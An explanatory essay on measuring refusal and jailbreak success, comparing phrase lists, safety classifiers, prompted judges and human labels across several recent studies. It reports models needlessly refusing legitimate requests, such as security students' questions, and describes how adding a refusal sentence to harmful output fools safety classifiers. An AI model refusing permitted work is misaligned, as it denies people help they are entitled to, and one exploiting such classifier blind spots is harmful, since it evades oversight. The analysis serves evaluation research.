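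Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that judges' error rates differ between conditions in jailbreak research. One group of researchers noticed that their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, an error they rarely saw with other models. Another group found that measured success falls as the tested model writes more, which could be because judges make more errors on long responses or on short ones. Some attacks may also produce more of the gibberish that judges misclassify as success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack, which they found jailbreak studies rarely do.

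Even with a perfect judge, some comparisons wouldn't be meaningful, because two studies can use "attack success rate" for different quantities. A paper on an attack called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an older attack called GCG. For each request, the new attack generated 392 responses across 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. GCG got only one response per request, so much of the gap could come from the number of attempts.

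Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two versions of Llama 2. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose sharply as they made the model's word choice more random. In a separate test, they sent one of the models 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a very random setting, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had a reported rate of 88%. Different judges produced the two figures, so the comparison is rough, but most of the other attacks did worse than repeating the unmodified requests.

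### Correcting a measured rate

If the error rates are known, the formula for q can be solved for the true rate:

a = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978). For the fine-tuned model that no longer apologises, the estimator gives (0.212 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.40, which is the true rate.

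This works only with error rates measured on the fine-tuned model. An evaluator who reused error rates measured before the fine-tune would calculate (0.212 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 21%. The same correction puts the original model at 40%, so the "corrected" fall would be 19 points, slightly worse than the uncorrected 18. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models requires a "judge-invariance assumption", that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. A phrase list is unlikely to satisfy that assumption when the intervention changes the model's wording.

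The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the evaluator has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a limited number of labels. If the labelled responses are separate from the ones being measured, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(q) + a² × Var(TPR) + (1 − a)² × Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose the evaluator runs the detector on 5,000 responses from the fine-tuned model, and readers label another 200, of which 80 are refusals. The margin of error is about 1 point for the raw rate of 21.2% and about 10 points for the corrected rate of 40%. Nearly all of the larger margin comes from the small number of labels, so generating more responses would hardly reduce it. The correction then divides by TPR − FPR, here 0.48, which roughly doubles the error.

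When TPR − FPR is close to zero or there are very few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. The study of catalogue recommendations had only three labelled examples from which to estimate the false positive rate for one film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When q is zero, the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. The check's output contained no information about the number of defects, so no correction could recover it.

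### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative starts from the readers' labels and uses the detector to make them more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. Readers label a random sample of responses from the condition, and the evaluator runs the detector on that sample and on a much larger set of unlabelled responses. The estimate is

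readers' rate in the sample + λ × (detector's rate on the large set − detector's rate in the sample)

Suppose readers find that 84 of 200 sampled responses are refusals, or 42%, and the detector flags 46 of the same 200, or 23%. On 5,000 other responses it flags 21.2%. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many refusals of the kind the detector can catch. The corrected estimate, in percent, is 42 + λ(21.2 − 23). The original version of the method sets λ = 1, which gives 40.2%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. Here λ would be about two thirds, which gives 40.8%.

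Misses by the detector don't bias this estimate, because they lower the detector's rate equally on the sample and on the large set. A poor detector contributes less to the estimate. If it flags nothing, the bracketed term is zero and the estimate is the readers' own rate, so the method still works in a case where the Rogan-Gladen correction fails.

The table gives approximate 95% margins for the worked example, with 200 random labels and 5,000 other responses from each version and a true rate of 40%.

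| Method | Before the fine-tune (TPR 0.95) | After the fine-tune (TPR 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±3.0 points | ±9.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 points | ±5.6 points |

Before the fine-tune, the detector more than halves the uncertainty with either method. After the fine-tune, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than averaging the 200 labels without the detector. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the detector's error rates, not to estimate the refusal rate directly. It makes more sense when the proportion of refusals in the labelled set differs from that in the condition, for example when an evaluator deliberately labelled equal numbers of refusals and answers.

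With PPI++, the difference between the two versions would have a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to show that the apparent 18-point fall is false, but not to detect a real change of 3 or 4 points. Most versions of the method also need a labelled sample chosen independently of what the labels turn out to be, so an evaluator can't simply apply this formula to responses picked because two detectors disagreed about them.

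### Two upper bounds and the difference between them

*Defensive Refusal Bias* compared refusal rates across conditions using a regex that agreed only moderately with readers (kappa = 0.60). The paper covers 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The regex flagged 12.2% of the exchanges as refusals. The rate was 30.5% when the prompt contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% otherwise. It was 21.8% when the student mentioned being authorised and 11.6% otherwise.

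In the validation sample of 200, the regex flagged 50% of responses and the readers' majority vote 35%. The paper concludes that its reported rates are "conservative upper bounds" and that the patterns remain "directionally valid". The published figures are enough to reconstruct the whole comparison:

| | Readers: refusal | Readers: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Regex: refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Regex: no refusal | 5 | 95 |

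This gives a TPR of 0.93 and an FPR of 0.27. The FPR can't be right for the whole dataset, because a detector that flagged 27% of ordinary answers could not have flagged only 12.2% of all responses. With these figures, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true refusal rate of −22%. The paper calls the sample random, but a random sample would have contained about 24 flagged responses, and this one contained 100.

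One possible explanation is that the researchers sampled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. In that case, 65% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones were refusals, and the estimate for the whole dataset is

0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123

The true rate would then be about the same as the measured one, and could easily be higher, since the 5% is based on five responses. The regex would appear to overcount in the sample only because the sample contained so many flagged responses. If the responses were sampled some other way, this estimate doesn't apply, and it is unclear what the sample shows about the dataset.

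Even if every measured refusal rate were an upper bound on the true rate, the difference between two measured rates would not be an upper bound on the true difference. If true refusal is at most 30.5% with attack vocabulary and at most 11.2% without it, the true difference could be anywhere from −11.2 to +30.5 points. Narrowing that range requires the detector's error rates for each condition, which the paper doesn't report.

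The regex's false positive rate (FPR) is likely to be higher on prompts with attack vocabulary, because two of its patterns match "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", phrases that might well appear in a helpful answer about an exploit but seldom in one about reading a log file. This would inflate the measured gap in refusal rates, but some of the gap is probably real, because the errors would have to differ a great deal to produce all of it. If models truly refused 12% of both kinds of prompt and the regex detected 65% of refusals, its FPR would need to be about 26% with attack vocabulary and 4% without.

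The finding about authorisation has better support, because the researchers also used a language model to remove the mention of authorisation from prompts while keeping the technical content. The measured refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks. False matches caused by the prompts' subject matter should be similar before and after the rewriting, so they largely cancel. However, the paper describes rewriting prompts that models had refused. If only those prompts were rewritten, some of the fall would have happened anyway, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it when asked again.

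### A detector and a classifier that move in opposite directions

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. To measure needless refusals, they searched for refusal phrases in responses to 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, they also ran LlamaGuard-3, a classifier built to detect harmful content. The base version in this table was not trained to follow instructions. ORPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

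| Version of Gemma | Phrase list | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned on example responses | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on responses with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| ORPO | 31.6% | 0.8% |

Measured with the phrase list, ordinary fine-tuning raised needless refusals from 1 to 90 out of 250 responses, but measured with LlamaGuard-3, it reduced them from 8 to 0. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem explain that the classifier measures a different construct. A polite refusal to answer a harmless question is itself harmless text, so LlamaGuard-3 should classify it as safe and miss the refusal. This is a good reason to prefer the phrase list for the fine-tuned versions.

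They explain the base model's result differently, suggesting that the phrase list missed refusals because an untuned model doesn't use stock wording. That may be true, but the 3.2% isn't evidence for it, because if LlamaGuard-3 can't recognise refusals, the 8 responses it counted could equally have contained unsafe text.

The paper reports no human labels for these responses. It relies on another study in which string matching came close to the judgement of three annotators on the same prompts, but that study doesn't give error rates for these versions of Gemma. For wording alone to explain the rise from 0.4% to 36.0%, the base model would have had to refuse about 90 prompts while using a listed phrase only once. This seems unlikely, and reading the base model's 250 responses would show whether it happened. The two fine-tuned versions also need checking against each other, because they learned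 from differently written responses and the gap between their rates, 36.0% and 0.8%, supports the paper's claim that training on reasoning reduces needless refusals.

### When the detector decides which responses count

Some studies use a refusal detector to remove responses before scoring the rest. The detector's errors then affect which questions remain in the comparison, as happened with the Rust programs that a code filter missed.

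In a hypothetical test of 100 medical questions, 80 easy and 20 hard, two versions of a model each answer 72 easy and 6 hard questions correctly, for an accuracy of 78%. On the hard questions, the original version begins, "I can't diagnose this, but", and then gives its best guess. The other, trained to sound friendly, gives the same guess after "That sounds worrying". A filter that removes answers containing "I can't" drops all 20 of the original's answers to hard questions and none of the friendly version's answers. The original now scores 72 out of 80, or 90%, while the friendly version still scores 78%, so the friendliness training appears to have lowered accuracy by 12 points.

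Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a filter like this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in about 1,600 real conversations as if they came from a close friend, then fine-tuned five models on the result. They also trained a "cold", matter-of-fact version of only two of the models. On four sets of questions, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. In the 2025 version of the study (*Nature* published a later one in April 2026), they searched every answer for 11 phrases, such as "i cannot", "i am unable" and "as an ai", and removed the matching answers from three of the four question sets. The table shows some of the largest differences in how many answers they removed.

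| Model and questions | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, medical | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Llama 8B, medical | 708 | 56 | not trained |
| Mistral Small, trivia | 14 | 147 | not trained |
| Mistral Small, common misconceptions | 94 | 261 | not trained |

The paper doesn't establish what the 633 and the 50 were. Warm training may have made Llama 70B more willing to answer medical questions, or it may have changed how the model hedges. The second explanation is plausible because the instructions for the warm rewriting asked for contractions such as "I'm", while the phrase list contains "i am unable" and "i am not able" but no contracted form of either. The paper also prints a warm answer in which another model suggests a diagnosis and adds that only a professional "can really make that call". A more formal model might have written "I cannot make a diagnosis", and the filter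 would have removed its answer. Two of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's scores for a sample of answers, but the paper reports no check of the phrase list.

The main result probably holds despite this. The published accuracy of the original Llama 70B differs slightly depending on whether the paper compares it with the warm version or the cold one, which suggests that when the filter removed one version's answer, the researchers also dropped the other version's answer to the same prompt. This pairing prevents the error in the medical example, since both versions would then score 90% on the same 80 questions, but it can't show how they compare on the dropped questions.

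The filter also removed fairly few answers. The medical set apparently had 14,000 responses per version, so the filter removed 4.5% of the original model's answers. Across all three filtered sets it removed about 2%, while accuracy on the unmodified questions fell by 4.8 points. For GPT-4o, the filter removed similar numbers of medical answers from the two versions (40 and 35), and accuracy still fell by 4.1 points. Filtering could change the size of the effect for some models, but it is unlikely to have produced all of it.

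In the fourth set, which concerned conspiracy theories, Ibrahim and colleagues kept refusals that matched the phrase list and counted them as correct. A refusal that used none of the listed phrases went to the GPT-4o judge, which could mark it wrong. The list therefore affected which questions counted in the other three sets and which answers earned points in the fourth.

### A conclusion that changed after regrading

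Failure First, a self-published research project, reports that detector errors led it to a false conclusion about defences against jailbreaks. It tested ten attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of three safety instructions in the system prompt. A keyword detector scored the 120 responses by looking for refusal phrases, step-by-step formatting and words related to the attack. From these scores, the project concluded that simple instructions did nothing to protect permissive models. It then had a language model grade the same responses.

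| Safety instruction | Successes by keywords | Successes by language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| One line | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Five rules | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| How to recognise attacks | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Failure First explains that a model with a safety instruction often discusses the attack at length before declining, and that the keyword detector classified such responses as compliance. Some attacks demanded an answer in a machine-readable format. The models used the format but entered "refuse" as the action, and the detector counted these responses as successful attacks too. Both mechanisms are plausible, and both would raise the false positive rate when a defence is present.

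The project treats the larger overcount in the defended conditions as evidence that the detector's error rates differ between conditions. But part of the difference would have occurred with equal error rates, because a defence that works leaves more failed attacks for the detector to miscount as successes. If the keyword detector caught every success that the language model found, its false-positive rate was 25% both with no instruction and with the instruction on recognising attacks. For that defence, the detector only shrank the measured effect, from 27 points to 20. The false-positive rate was higher with the one-line instruction (36%) and the five rules (38%), though only by a few responses.

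The evidence is too thin to show that the defences work. Each combination of model and instruction had ten responses, and Failure First acknowledges that no comparison between conditions was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. It also states that the most permissive model's success rate under language-model grading "dropped" with the one-line instruction, but by its own figures the rate was 10% both before and after. Keyword grading had given 80% in both cases. The regrading suggests that the 80% was badly inflated, but it also leaves only one successful attack in ten for a defence to prevent.

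The share of keyword-detected successes that the language model confirms depends on how often attacks succeed. In Failure First's experiment, again assuming that keyword matching missed no successes, this share was 67% with no defence and 17% with the one-line instruction. In a larger set of 4,875 responses it was only a third, and the project also generalises too far from this figure when it suggests that a published success rate of 60% might really be 20%. Failure First reports no human labels for the 120 responses in its experiment, so the experiment shows that two automated methods disagree, and more in some conditions than in others, but not how often the language model was right.

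## Whether model judges measure the construct better

A model judge reads the user's request along with the response, so in principle it can recognise a reply that withholds a fake review without saying so, a refusal in unfamiliar words, or a reply that declines and then helps anyway. Some judges are classifiers trained for the task, and others are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, called prompted judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Classifiers appeared in 39 of them, prompted judges in 35 and refusal phrases in 14, with some overlap.

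### What judges gain over phrase lists

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared three refusal detectors with the labels of two annotators. The published rates imply a sample of 200 responses, including 94 refusals. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of those refusals, mostly indirect ones, and would have given a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of the annotators' 47%. Its agreement with the annotators' labels (kappa 0.54) was lower than that of GPT-4o (0.88) or a classifier trained to detect refusals (0.80). The classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.81).

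The gap was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). Phrase matching agreed with annotators on 90.0% of responses (kappa 0.80), and WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, on 96.3% (kappa 0.93). Both figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed, such as cases of partial compliance, so they probably overstate how well both methods perform.

A judge can also have a high overall kappa but make a large error in one condition. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.90 on 97 responses, and in all five of its errors it counted a safe response as a successful attack. It put the success rate for one control condition at 32.3%, well above what human readers found. The paper treats this as reassuring because the error made its reported effect smaller, but the same error in a different condition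 would have exaggerated the effect.

### The same responses under different judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tests model judges on 596 responses that three people had each labelled as harmful or not. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and small open language models that Gao prompted with a short question. The last column gives the share of responses that each judge would report as successful attacks, calculated from the published rates. By human majority vote, the share was 45%.

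| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted judges, but this test favoured the classifier. The 596 responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate that classifier, and Gao did not tune the prompt for the language models. Gao also tested no large commercial model, so the true positive rate of 0.06 is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would answer the same question.

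The HarmBench classifier did worse on other data. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), it agreed with experts on only 78.3% of cases and had a false positive rate of 26.8%, partly because it flagged many responses to harmless prompts. Wan and colleagues ran it on 1,040 responses to one attack on two Llama models. Their annotator judged 48 of these to be successes, and the classifier caught 27 of them, a true positive rate of 0.56.

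They also ran a phrase list and other judges on the same responses. The kappas in this table follow from their published counts.

| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | Other responses counted as successes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

The phrase list beat two of the three classifiers. This is not very surprising, because the attack mostly failed and both target models are older ones that tend to refuse in stock phrases. The best evaluator was GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question and written criteria for harm (kappa 0.81). Another GPT-4o prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5, which put the attack's success rate at 4.6% if a 3 counted as a success but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

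Two of the classifiers ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite orders. HarmBench gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though that gap could be chance. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. HarmBench missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation scored the response without the request, and it flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator didn't label as successful attacks. The phrase list identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation seems to have responded to the topic, much as a toxicity word list does.

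One person labelled all 1,040 responses, using a criterion that Wan and colleagues wrote after a pilot. The criterion required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news but only an attempt at instructions for weapons or hacking. Another reasonable criterion would change some of the errors in the table, but the classifiers would still disagree.

### Refusal cues in model judges

Judges can rely on refusal wording too. Gao added harmless text to responses that each judge had correctly called harmful, without altering the harmful part. For the prompted judges, between 57% and 100% of verdicts changed to "not harmful" under at least one of four additions. A refusal sentence alone changed between 39% and 88%. The highest figures come from only 16 responses. For the HarmBench classifier, 3.4% of verdicts changed, although an attack computed from its published weights changed 21 out of 30.

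Two annotators then read 80 of the responses whose verdicts had changed. After settling five disagreements, they judged all 80 to be still harmful. In two of the disagreements, the added refusal had misled one of the annotators as well.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for the source of this weakness in training data. One widely used data set for safety classifiers contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier can therefore do well in training by treating any refusal as safe, even when harmful help follows it.

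Nine classifiers were tested on harmful responses with a refusal added. For the five with known training data, the table gives the share of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of three added sentences changed the verdict to "unharmful".

| Classifier | Added refusal | Other added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
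| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard flagged 67% of the harmful responses at first, but only 30% after the most effective refusal. The two Nemotron classifiers learned from data with more varied safe responses, including ones that explain a danger or suggest an alternative. This variety probably helped, but the classifiers differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

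WildGuard also predicts whether a response is a refusal. For about half of these harmful responses, at least one added sentence changed that label from compliance to refusal. A classifier that agrees closely with annotators on ordinary responses can therefore make the same mistake as a phrase list when a model declines and then helps. WildGuard isn't simply matching words, because a fragment of the same sentence without the refusal changed none of its verdicts on harm, and complete refusals changed more verdicts than partial ones. Refusal is a more meaningful cue than the word "sorry", but a response that contains a refusal can still be harmful.

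The weakness seems partly fixable. Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a small set of internal components linked to it in seven classifiers. This cut the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely affected how well the classifiers recognised real refusals.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) studied judges that compare two responses and choose the safer one. They gave 11 judges pairs of responses that differed only by an added apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the apologetic version, with a net preference of 97 out of a maximum of 100. Command R Plus almost always called a tie, and Command R leaned towards the version without the apology. Adding the apology to every response from one of two competing models, which is closer to normal use, shifted the win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

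The study's added apology also states a refusal, so the test can't separate the effect of the apology from that of the refusal. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But in the study, judges that agreed more with humans weren't necessarily less sensitive to such additions.

### Accuracy depends on what the judge has to decide

*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that won't help users get around unjust or absurd rules, used one model judge to assign several labels and had two reviewers check them. The judge's kappa with the reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether a response helped, deflected or refused outright, but only 0.59 and 0.51 on whether it engaged with the user's reasons for breaking the rule, and 0.56 and 0.50 on whether the request was harmful. The judge found both engagement and harm too often. When it found no harm, the reviewers' consensus always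 agreed, so *Blind Refusal* treats the judge's negative labels as the reliable ones.

Agreement varied even more in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges agreed with human consensus at a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. Its overall kappa of 0.74 was no better than that of the best single judge (0.75). Voting removes errors only when the judges make different ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly for their opposing biases. Combining them helped more, but apologies still affected the result.

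People also find some of these questions hard. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators agreed well on whether a response was a refusal (kappa 0.85) but poorly on a 1-to-5 rating of how well it drew on psychology (0.20). Kappa treats a one-point difference as a complete disagreement, which explains part of the gap. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three coders of educational conversations had an overlap of only 0.52 between their label sets after three rounds of practice. When people agree this poorly, their labels can't establish whether a judge is accurate.

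### A rule that corrected a judge

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) used a rule to find a judge's mistakes. They gave 26 models survey questions about values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Their "safety tax" is the refusal rate on 29 questions about sensitive subjects, such as gender equality, minus the rate on 47 harmless questions. They detected refusals with a regex for common phrases and then a small language model that read the whole response.

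Three annotators read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. Their agreement was near-perfect (kappa 0.976). A typical response contained a statement that the model had no data on the question, followed by an estimate of "3". Others contained a refusal to give a personal opinion, followed by the requested number.

The researchers also used a rule-based screen for such cases. It marked 138 of the 500 responses as probably mislabelled, and the annotators confirmed 123 of them. It marked another 345 as clear refusals, and the annotators disputed none. The published counts leave 17 responses in neither group, and 13 of those must have been answers.

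Of the 218,901 refusals that the judge had found, the screen flagged 79,818 (36.5%) as probably not genuine. Removing them lowered the average safety tax from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. Two models accounted for the whole drop. The tax fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B, both of which write long, hedged answers. The average for the other 24 models rose slightly.

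The paper's main claim is that when a model refuses, the probabilities it gives to each possible answer are closer to real survey results than the answers it gives freely. The advantage was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it grew to 0.030 when the researchers excluded the flagged responses. This is good evidence that the mislabelled refusals didn't produce the effect.

The correction itself is less certain. The screen flagged 27.6% of the 500 responses but 36.5% of the full set, a gap far too large to be chance if the 500 were a simple random sample, so its accuracy on the sample may not hold for the rest. The correction also can only remove false refusals, not add refusals the judge missed. Where the tax rose for some models, the screen must therefore have removed a larger share of responses to harmless questions than to sensitive ones. Missed refusals, the explanation Zahraei and colleagues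 suggest, can't account for the rise.

### Agreement and the construct

All these studies measured accuracy by agreement with humans. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that such agreement shows reliability, not construct validity. The argument concerns language models that code texts for social scientists, but it applies equally to refusal judges. A model can reach the same label as a trained reader by using a cue that usually accompanies the construct, and its agreement score will be the same as if it had identified the construct itself.

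Model judges and human raters may also rely on word cues. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

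A model judge's results also depend on its prompt. In one study that Pita describes, changing the prompt took a model from finding appeals to authority 96% more often than human coders to finding them 38% less often in the same texts.

In the proposed remedy, "grain calibration", the researcher divides the construct into yes-or-no questions that follow from its definition. The model answers each question separately and quotes the passage that supports its answer. A written rule then combines the answers, and the researcher compares the rule's weights with the theory. For refusal, the questions might be whether the response delivers what the user requested, whether it says that the model won't do the task, and whether the obstacle is a lack of ability. If a judge's labels depended almost entirely on the second question, the researcher would see this in the weights. StrongREJECT already does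 something similar by scoring refusal, specificity and convincingness separately and combining the scores with a formula.

This proposal presents no new data, and a model could still use a shortcut to answer each small question. Pita accepts that a visible process can be the wrong one. The weights also come from fitting the rule to human labels, so the method still depends partly on agreement with people.

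Pita goes too far in claiming that no current method can distinguish a shortcut from genuine measurement. Adding a refusal to a harmful answer tests one shortcut directly, and WildGuard failed that test despite its high agreement with annotators. Such tests find only the cues that someone thinks to try, which is a good reason to also examine how a judge reaches its verdict.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another more on texts that also divide human coders. This is some evidence that models don't just follow arbitrary cues. It suggests that models and people find the same texts ambiguous, though the same pattern could appear if both rely on the same surface cues.

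### When a pattern is the better instrument

Some constructs are defined entirely by the text of the output. Suppose an evaluator puts the invented code "heron-4417" in a confidential document and wants to know whether the model ever reveals it. Searching for that string measures this better than a model judge could, because the outcome is the appearance of the string. The same is true when a task requires a set format, such as a single letter or valid JSON, and the evaluator is testing whether the model complied.

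A string search only supports claims about whether the string appeared. If a search finds a secret code in 2% of responses, the model may have leaked the secret more often, for example by writing the code backwards. Likewise, a response that passes a check for valid JSON may still contain a refusal.

A pattern can also be good enough when the string it matches isn't itself the outcome, provided that the wording is fixed and people have checked the pattern in every condition. They need to check it again after fine-tuning the model, changing the system prompt or adding a second model. The screen in the survey study probably worked so well because each answer was a number from a short scale, which a rule can detect far more easily than it can detect whether a response helps with an open request.

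### Choosing and combining instruments

| | Pattern | Trained classifier | Prompted judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | High if the string is the outcome, low for indirect refusals | Good on text like its training data, but may follow refusal cues | Can apply a new definition, but varies with model, prompt and question | Usually the best guide to meaning, but weak for vague criteria |
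| Reproducibility | Exact | Nearly exact with saved weights | Some verdicts change between runs | Readers differ |
| Cost | Almost none | Modest computing | A fee per response, or computing | Highest |
| Change over time | Rule stays fixed while models' wording changes | Stays fixed until someone retrains it | A provider may change or withdraw the model | Old labels last, but new readers may apply the definition differently |

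The differences in reproducibility are real but often small. Gao ran a compressed copy of the HarmBench classifier, and it matched the stored original verdicts on 98.7% of responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran prompted judges at the setting meant to remove randomness, and up to 5.7% of the verdicts still changed. These changes mostly cancelled out, moving win rates by at most 0.6 points.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* rejected GPT-4o as too expensive for about 20,000 responses. At the rate Souly and colleagues reported in 2024, scoring that many would cost only a few dollars, though a more expensive judge or longer responses would cost more. Human reading remains the main expense, so it makes sense to reserve it for the responses where it is most useful.

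Suppose an evaluator compares refusals under two system prompts, with 1,000 responses for each. The evaluator first uses a rule to separate the blank and blocked responses, say 50 per prompt, and reports them as their own category. A phrase list and a prompted judge then independently label the remaining 950 per prompt. The judge receives the request and answers narrow questions, such as whether the response delivers what the user wanted.

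If the two methods disagree on 60 responses in one condition and 140 in the other, people read all 200. They also read 150 random responses from each condition on which the methods agree, without seeing either method's label. That makes 500 readings instead of 1,900. If the agreed samples contain no errors, the remaining error in each condition is at most about 2 percentage points by the rule of three. If they contain errors, the evaluator has to correct the rates with the human labels.

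The evaluator should then check whether the conclusion depends on the judge. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which tests whether models write accurate references, used exact matching to label 94.1% of the fields and a judge to label the rest. The judge's kappa with a human annotator was only 0.67, but the models ranked in the same order when the study counted only the fields that needed no judge. This check is rarely possible for refusals, because few responses exactly match a stored answer. The evaluator can instead report the comparison three times, using the phrase list's labels, the judge's labels and the human-corrected labels, and save the judge's version and prompt so that others can repeat it.
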